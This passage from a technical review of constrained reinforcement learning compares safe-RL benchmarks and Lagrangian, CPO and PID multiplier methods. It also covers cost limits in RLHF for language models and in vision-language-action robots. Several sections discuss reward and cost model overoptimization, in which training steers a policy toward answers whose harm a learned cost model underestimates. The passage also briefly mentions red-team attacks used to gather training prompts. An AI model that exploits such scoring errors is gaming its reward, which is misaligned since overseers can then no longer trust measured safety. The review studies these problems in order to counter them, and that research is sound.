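| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO kept most of the reward but reduced constraint violation by only about 40%. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the violation but lost at least two thirds of the reward. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that breaks it, so the Lagrangian methods ranked higher.

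That rule suits a non-negotiable limit, but it can favour policies that achieve almost nothing. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 5% of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian earned none, though both came close to the limit. CPO earned 55%, but its violation was slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignores cost. Since the unconstrained algorithms taught Doggo to walk, and the Lagrangian methods found useful safe policies for Point, the difficulty seems to be learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

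In its announcement, OpenAI said the Lagrangian methods' advantage overturned a 2017 finding by Achiam and colleagues that CPO enforced limits better than a learned multiplier. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Even in 2017, the multiplier method had usually met the limit by the end of training, so CPO's large violations in the newer experiments were more surprising than the multiplier method's success.

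Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than the originals. They also left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017. Its absence probably explains only part of the gap, because the 2017 ant policies nearly met their limits without it.

Smaller batches may have contributed to CPO's violations in Safety Gym, where each update used 30 episodes for Point and Car and 60 for Doggo, compared with about 200 or more in the 2017 Gather tasks. This made the cost estimates noisier. But noise alone would leave CPO below the limit about as often as above it, so violations this large suggest that its steps regularly cut cost by less than estimated.

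### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym relied on an interface to its physics simulator that received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite without that interface and added more robots, speed-limit tasks, camera-only tasks, and tasks in which several agents control different limbs of one body. It also adjusted the physics of the Point and Car robots to stop them shaking, so scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable.

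OpenAI's original algorithm code had also gone unmaintained. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a library that covers most of the methods in the preceding sections. OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* lists final rewards and costs on six speed-limit tasks and eight navigation tasks, after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25. The table below shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit.

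| Method | Speed-limit tasks (of 6) | Navigation tasks (of 8) | Average navigation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| PCPO | 6 | 1 | 43 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| TRPO with PID | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| PPO with PID | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 1 | 34 |
| CUP | 6 | 1 | 79 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| TRPO with early termination | 6 | 8 | 24 |

CPO met the cost limit on every speed-limit task, where a robot can lower its cost simply by slowing down, but on none of the navigation tasks, where the layout changes each episode. On navigation, the Lagrangian methods came closer to the limit than CPO, as they did in Safety Gym. However, they still exceeded it on most tasks, whereas Ray and colleagues had found them fairly reliable.

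The two sets of results differ more sharply on reward. CPO kept an average of 62% of PPO's return on Safety Gym's dense layouts, but between 1% and 20% on the four dense tasks in OmniSafe's results. In 2019, CPO supposedly kept reward at the expense of safety, but in OmniSafe's results it lost most of the reward and still exceeded the limit.

Early termination appears to perform best, mainly because it ends an episode as soon as the agent has used up its cost budget, which has little to do with learning. On five of the eight navigation tasks, its average cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which means that the agent used the whole budget every time and the simulator then stopped. This design is reasonable for a machine that can safely switch itself off, but not for a car on a motorway.

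### GUARD and a limit of zero

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared seven constrained methods using the same TRPO base and network size, so that differences in the results would come mainly from how each method handles cost. The robots include arms and a drone, and some hazards chase the robot. The cost limit was zero throughout.

Two of the seven methods correct individual actions. One of them, the safety layer, replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a learned linear model predicts to be safe. The table lists return, then cost, on a task of reaching goals among eight hazards.

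| Method | Point | Ant | Three-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no constraint) | 26.2 / 7.5 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 19.9 / 23.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.1 |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 |
| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 21.5 / 16.3 |
| IPO | 20.3 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 2.4 / 12.6 |
| Safety layer | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 |

With the simple point robot, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian did about equally well. With the ant, CPO behaved almost exactly like unconstrained TRPO, while TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 65% and the return by 41%. This matches the pattern in Safety Gym despite the different code and robots, and is the best evidence that the 2019 reversal was not just an artifact of one implementation.

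Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about methods that correct actions. They write in one place that these methods reduce cost better than the Lagrangian methods and CPO, and in another that these methods are the least effective of the three groups. Their figures support either claim, depending on the robot. The safety layer had the lowest cost with the arm, but nearly six times the unconstrained cost with the ant, whose movements a linear model predicts poorly.

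A limit of zero also puts some methods at a disadvantage. The standard multiplier rule can then never lower λ, which may explain part of the Lagrangian method's lost reward. The effect on IPO is worse, because its barrier requires slack below the limit, and no policy can have slack when the limit is zero. IPO's poor scores in GUARD are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under a limit that allows slack.

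### Frontiers from fixed multipliers

Benchmark tables usually show one point per method, without showing what reward was achievable at that cost. Spoor and colleagues supply that comparison with the frontiers they traced from 25 fixed multipliers, on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. At two cost limits per task, they also compared the best fixed multiplier, the standard gradient rule and a PID controller. With ten runs of everything, that makes

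8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs

of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours. Returns and costs are averages over the last 5% of training.

The steeper the frontier, the more reward a policy loses when the cost limit is tightened. On the circle task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and almost flat beyond it. On the button task, it is close to a straight line. For the hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

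The slope of a frontier depends on the units of reward, so slopes do not compare well between tasks. The speed-limit tasks have steeper frontiers than the navigation tasks partly because returns on the speed-limit tasks run into the thousands. A steep frontier also does not mean that a task is hard to learn.

The hopper's curve can't be the true frontier, because the true frontier never gets steeper as the limit loosens. Mixing a cautious policy with a fast one would beat the policies in the curve's flat stretch. PPO may have failed to find the best policy for some multipliers, or Spoor and colleagues' smoothing may have distorted the curve. Either way, measured frontiers show what one algorithm achieved, and a better trade-off may be possible. In a preliminary test on the circle task, a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, produced a less favourable frontier.

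### The winner changes with the limit

The navigation results show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of limit.

| Task | Limit | Gradient: return | Gradient: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
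| Button | 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |

With a limit of 10, PID control exceeded it on three of the four tasks, while the gradient rule met it on all four. With a limit of 25, the gradient rule exceeded it on three tasks and PID control on one. Testing only one of these limits could therefore have made either rule look safer, depending on which limit was chosen.

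The difference in return was widest on the goal task with a limit of 10, where PID control earned more than three times as much as the gradient rule but at nearly three times the allowed cost. With a limit of 25, the gradient rule earned about the same return as PID control had at 10, at a slightly lower cost. PID control was therefore no more efficient, and the two rules had reached different points near the same frontier. No method met the limit of 25 on this task, and even the best fixed multiplier had a cost of 25.5.

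Of the methods that stayed within the limit, the gradient rule had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID control in six and a fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, no method stayed within the limit.

Some of these wins mean little because costs varied widely between runs. On the push task, the gradient rule exceeded the cost limit of 25 by 0.35 on average, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 2.4, so the average is uncertain by about 0.75. On the button task, PID control met the limit with an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.4. If the costs were normally distributed, nearly half of the runs exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues suggest that users might train to a stricter limit for this reason.

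The comparison is also less fair to PID control than it looks. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term, which they describe as the most common choice in practice. Its proportional gain is thousands of times smaller than the values that worked well for Stooke and colleagues.

The integral term is slow too. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates. On the goal task with a limit of 10, PID control finished with an excess cost of 17.5. An excess of that size adds 0.00175 to λ per update through the integral term, or about 3 over a whole run. The gradient rule, with a learning rate of 0.035, would add 0.6 in a single update. Since λ started at 1 and the best fixed value for this limit was 4.67, the run may have ended before the PID controller could raise λ far enough.

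Spoor and colleagues recommend that future papers test each task at two or three limits, with at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. For the goal task, they suggest 15 and 40. They do not list the usual limit of 25 for any task.

### Training costs, tuning and code

The OmniSafe results and the main comparison by Spoor and colleagues cover only the end of training, so they omit earlier violations, which PID control is mainly meant to reduce.

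Safety Gym's cost rate covers the whole of training. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the final policy's violation, but over training they still caused about a quarter as much violation as unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues think this reflects a basic limit of algorithms that discard old experience, which must keep having accidents to keep learning from them. They expect methods that store past data or learn a model of the environment to do better.

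Unequal tuning can distort a comparison as much as the choice of limit can. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the reported scores may be well below what each could achieve. GUARD's shared settings reduce this problem, but a setting that suits one method may not suit another.

The same algorithm can score very differently in different implementations. To check their library, OmniSafe, Ji, Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary PPO in it and in two other well-known libraries. On the hopper, the average return was 2,680 in OmniSafe and 1,835 and 839 in the other two. On a swimming robot, the library that had scored 839 did best, with 274, compared with 113 for OmniSafe and 38 for the third library. These gaps are larger than many of the improvements that papers claim for a new way of handling cost, so scores copied from another paper are a poor baseline.

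### Newer benchmarks and changing conditions

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots that cross a floor or run in a straight line. Spoor and colleagues would like to see frontiers for other kinds of problem, and point to two benchmarks from 2025. HASARD tests agents that work from visual input, and SafeOR-Gym covers practical problems in operations research.

Coursey and colleagues instead changed the conditions during training. The running robot that lost and regained a leg was a half-cheetah, which has one front and one back leg, and the change came every million steps. An ant lost and regained two of its four legs in the same way. In a third test, a robot arm turned off a tap, pressed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated the sequence, while trying not to tip over a coffee mug. The cost in that test was the mug's tilt in degrees. An automated search tuned each method's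 settings for each benchmark, and every method had five runs. The table gives reward, or success rate for the arm, followed by total cost.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 2,079 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 9,181 | 89% / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 496 | 2,709 / 886 | 85% / 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 831 | 2,676 / 1,010 | 12% / 55,758 |
| PPO with PID | 1,488 / 577 | 2,689 / 801 | 1% / 18,057 |
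| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 393 | 2,690 / 312 | 14% / 25,014 |

CPO had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on the two running robots and a higher cost with the arm, which had to avoid an obstacle. OmniSafe's results show the same division between running and obstacle tasks. With the arm, CPO kept most of its success rate, while PID control achieved the lowest cost by hardly ever completing a task. The arm's costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the standard deviations were often larger than the averages.

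CPO showed the most forgetting of the constrained methods. When the half-cheetah returned to a condition it had met before, CPO had lost 59% of the reward it had gained there, compared with 24% for PID control. CPO's cost also jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed, and again when the arm later returned to the button.

Safe EWC, developed by Coursey and colleagues, had the lowest cost on both running robots, with reward similar to or better than that of the other constrained methods. It discourages changes to the network parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks and applies a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost. On the running robots, each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, so the penalty is 5. On the robot arm, each step with a mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so the penalty is 450, and the arm completed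 only 14% of its tasks.

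## Cost limits in training language models and robots

For a chatbot, the cost has to come from human judgement, usually through a second neural network trained to imitate that judgement, because no simulator can count harmful answers the way Safety Gym's counts unsafe steps.

A language model fits the constrained framework as the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model in three stages. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to get higher scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the text from drifting too far. Because each answer gets a single score, each person comparing answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm,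 and people weigh them differently.

### Separate labels for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness and added a cost limit to RLHF. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it carried no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

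The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings by minimising

−log σ( R(better answer) − R(worse answer) ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The cost model C learns from the harm rankings in the same way, with an extra term, −log σ(s × C(answer)), where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. Rankings alone would show only which answer is worse. The extra term sets the border between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero, so the designer can choose a meaningful limit.

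During training, the multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

which is the standard update applied to the logarithm of λ. It keeps λ positive without a floor, but a small multiplier recovers slowly. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, λ rises by 0.04 if it starts at 1, but by only 0.0004 if it starts at 0.1.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts it handled badly. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

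Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared answers in pairs, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answer to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These results are from 2023, and the original model gave harmful answers about half the time, so they are weak evidence of how much a cost limit would improve a current model.

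The better test of the method compares it with fixed penalties, using GPT-4 as the judge. Dai and colleagues tried seven penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the weights in between still did worse than the learned multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to prompts with images and reported gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

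### Severe answers behind a safe average

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the cost of every possible answer at or below zero, which Wachi and colleagues would class as an almost-sure limit on each step. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead.

Limiting this average is a weaker constraint than the one in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative, so a low average caps the share of disastrous episodes. The cost model in Safe RLHF gives harmless answers negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15 average −3, which meets the limit exactly. Lowering the limit makes harmful answers rarer in practice, but it doesn't cap their share.

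Counting each harmful answer as 1 and each harmless one as 0 would restore the cap, but a rude remark would then count as much as working instructions for a weapon. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If one prompt in 200 asks for something dangerous, a model that always complies but is otherwise harmless still meets a 1% limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that change the constraint. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, while RAD compares the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

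### Errors in a learned cost

As with robots, training steers a language model towards actions whose cost is underestimated. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the corresponding problem with reward models, using a fixed model in place of people to label the training data for a second, imperfect one. Optimising too far against the second model can lower the score given by the first. The study tested reward models, but a cost model learns from similar comparisons and should have the same weakness.

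A cost limit partly reduces this danger, because λ falls once the average cost is below the limit, which weakens the policy's incentive to lower its estimated cost further. However, training on the reward still reinforces helpful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as acceptable.

The cost models from the three rounds of Safe RLHF ranked only 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. Their accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second, when the data began to include prompts from attacks. Because the cost model is retrained in each round, it can learn from answers that the previous one scored wrongly. Harm also fell according to the crowdworkers' labels, not just the cost models' estimates, so the language model did not improve merely by exploiting the cost models' errors.

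Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop a policy from pursuing a flawed reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality. As either reward rose, this average rose until the reward reached what they call its proxy point, and then fell. Because the rewards are correlated, the best combination of the two differed from their separate proxy points.

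Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at a target value, its proxy point. Because each reward must equal its target, the multipliers can be negative. A reward below its target gets more weight, and one that stays above its target eventually gets a negative weight, which penalises the policy for earning it.

Moskovitz and colleagues' method scored higher than ordinary PPO when each had ten preliminary runs, which their method used to find its targets, called proxy points, and PPO used to tune weights. Their method also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Moving the targets up or down by 10% reduced the final score. Finding the targets requires some access to the true measure, which for a real chatbot means paying people to judge its answers. The study included no human evaluation.

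*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model and ran into the familiar problem of multipliers staying high for too long after the policy had met its targets. The function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 also slowed their adjustment, so the paper replaced it with clipping to the same range.

### Solving for the multiplier first

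The KL penalty in RLHF offers a way round the delay. Let π₀ be the original model and β the strength of the penalty. For a fixed λ, the best of all possible policies gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp( (R − λC)/β ).

Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian gives the dual function directly:

D(λ) = λd + β × average over prompts of ln( average over π₀'s answers of exp( (R − λC)/β ) )

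Every term depends only on answers from the original model, so evaluating D doesn't require training a new policy. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues use an equivalent formula for a minimum safety score. They score a stored set of answers, find the λ that minimises D, and then fine-tune the language model once with that λ. In their experiments, the estimate of λ settled quickly as they added prompts.

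Like the entropy bonus that Lu and colleagues used, the penalty also breaks ties between policies, so the best policy changes smoothly with λ. If the traveller takes the fast road half the time under the original policy and β is 1, the best p is 0.2 at λ = 7.39. Setting λ 0.1 too low raises the best p only to about 0.217.

The formula assumes that the language model can represent the ideal policy exactly. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that one-shot methods therefore miss the optimum for a real network, while methods that update the policy and the multiplier together often fail to converge. Their method alternates between maximising the Lagrangian over policies and updating λ, so unlike one-shot methods it requires training the model more than once. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment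 via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead applies the optimistic updates used in ReLOAD.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) swaps the objective and the constraint, maximising safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. In a test with two candidate answers per prompt, the method cut the estimated constraint violation from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on 74,000 training examples and to zero on 7,000 test examples. Safety scores also rose. Because learned models supplied all of these scores, the result shows that the method can enforce a limit on its own estimates, but not whether people would find the answers better.

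### Constrained GRPO

Many language models now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and GRPO computes the advantage of each answer from the others:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) added cost limits and learned multipliers to GRPO. They found that it matters whether the algorithm combines reward and cost before standardising the result or standardises each one first.

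Suppose one answer in a group of ten breaks a rule, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.3, while the reward has a standard deviation of 3. If the two are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5, combining them before standardising gives the standardised reward a weight of about 1 and the standardised cost a weight of about 0.1. The rule then has little influence despite its equal nominal weight. Standardising each before combining them keeps both weights at 0.5.

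Combining first preserves the Lagrangian's trade-off within each group. Girgis and colleagues standardise first and acknowledge that this does not preserve the original objective exactly, but they argue that the multipliers behave better. Standardising also hides how severe a violation is. If nine answers in a group have zero cost and the tenth has a positive cost, the tenth's standardised cost is 3 whether its original cost was 1 or 1,000.

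In their largest test, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned driving routes on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. The model had to avoid collisions that were its own fault, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives results on real scenes not used in training.

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
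|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Fixed-weight GRPO and the constrained methods standardise each signal first unless otherwise marked in the table. Learned multipliers clearly helped, but none of the methods met all three targets. With Constrained GRPO, the model mainly learned to stay on the drivable area. It still caused a collision in 4.3% of scenes, hardly fewer than before training and over four times the allowed rate. With PPO-Lagrangian, the collision rate was 1.4%, but the model made less progress along the route.

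On synthetic scenes that required the model to correct its course, PPO-Lagrangian also had the better overall score, 0.54 against 0.52. Constrained GRPO avoided at-fault collisions in only 85% of those scenes. A policy can therefore come close to a target during training but fall far short of it in less familiar situations. All the driving was simulated, so the results don't show how real drivers would react to the car.

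Constraints protected accuracy better in school mathematics. Girgis and colleagues rewarded short solutions and set minimum rates for correct answers and proper formatting. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7% of answers right, compared with 76.8% under an earlier multi-objective method, which produced solutions half as long. PPO-Lagrangian reached 89.1% with somewhat longer solutions.

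*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applied constrained GRPO to simulated clinical decisions, where the most serious error is failing to escalate an urgent case. The safety multiplier λ would have grown large enough to destabilise training, so the researchers capped it at 6. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty and cannot rise further if violations continue. The paper states that the cap leaves no hard guarantee of safety, and it reports the measured safety levels.

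### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such a model with a learned multiplier for each kind of cost. They trained it in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes, where the robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. The robot incurred a cost for getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles it had seen earlier, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects or touching dangerous equipment.

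The limit was 20% of the cost of a model trained only for task success. The table gives success rates and average costs per episode.

| Task | Trained for success only | Fixed cost penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

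Compared with training for success alone, SafeVLA reduced the total cost across the three tasks by 83.58% and raised the success rate by about three percentage points. Success and safety can improve together because a robot that keeps hitting a door doesn't reach the next room. On the hardest task, there were still eight unsafe events per episode, which would be far too many in a home.

The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simpler one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the success rate fell to 64.5%.

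SafeVLA also exceeded its cost limit when the appearance of its surroundings changed. For finding objects, the limit was about 2.3, which is 20% of the unconstrained model's cost. Changing the colours, lighting or materials, or all three, raised SafeVLA's cost to between 2.5 and 3.2. On the hardest task, new colours raised it to 15.3. These costs were still far below the unconstrained model's costs under normal conditions.

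The most encouraging result was on instructions that the robot could not carry out, where SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2. The model trained only for success averaged 71.7 and kept colliding with things while making no progress.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that SafeVLA penalises cost even where the robot is in no danger. Their method, ShieldVLA, learns to predict the smallest safety margin that the robot can maintain from each situation. Where the predicted margin is large enough, training optimises only reward, and elsewhere it optimises only safety. This switching rule resembles CRPO's, but it depends on the situation instead of the average cost of a batch. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, ShieldVLA's cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

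ShieldVLA also gets its safety signal from a learned judge. A vision-language model scores each camera image for factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. ShieldVLA then calibrates these scores against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Every image from an unsafe episode is labelled unsafe, including those from before the danger arose. Tayal and Nambi therefore report measured safety and do not claim that the trained robot is certain to stay safe.

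*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy with constrained GRPO inside a learned world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. This avoids real accidents during training, but the estimated cost will omit any hazard that the world model fails to predict. *VLSA* (2025) avoids retraining by adding a layer that enforces explicit safety constraints while the robot operates.

### From simulation to hardware

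Training in simulation is the sensible choice for these models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that trials on physical robots are expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences, whereas a language model's bad answers during training do not.

Zhang and colleagues transferred SafeVLA to a real two-armed robot for a pick-up task. They adjusted the simulator's physics to match the robot and used separate vision models to convert noisy camera images into object positions. The robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. This shows that the behaviour can transfer, but one task with so much preparation is not enough to establish a collision rate or to show that the policy could work from raw images in an unfamiliar home. The hardware test also did not include fetching objects from other rooms, the task with the highest simulated cost.

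The hardware trials with smaller policies give clearer results but are also short. Even with no collisions in Kim and Oh's ten runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.
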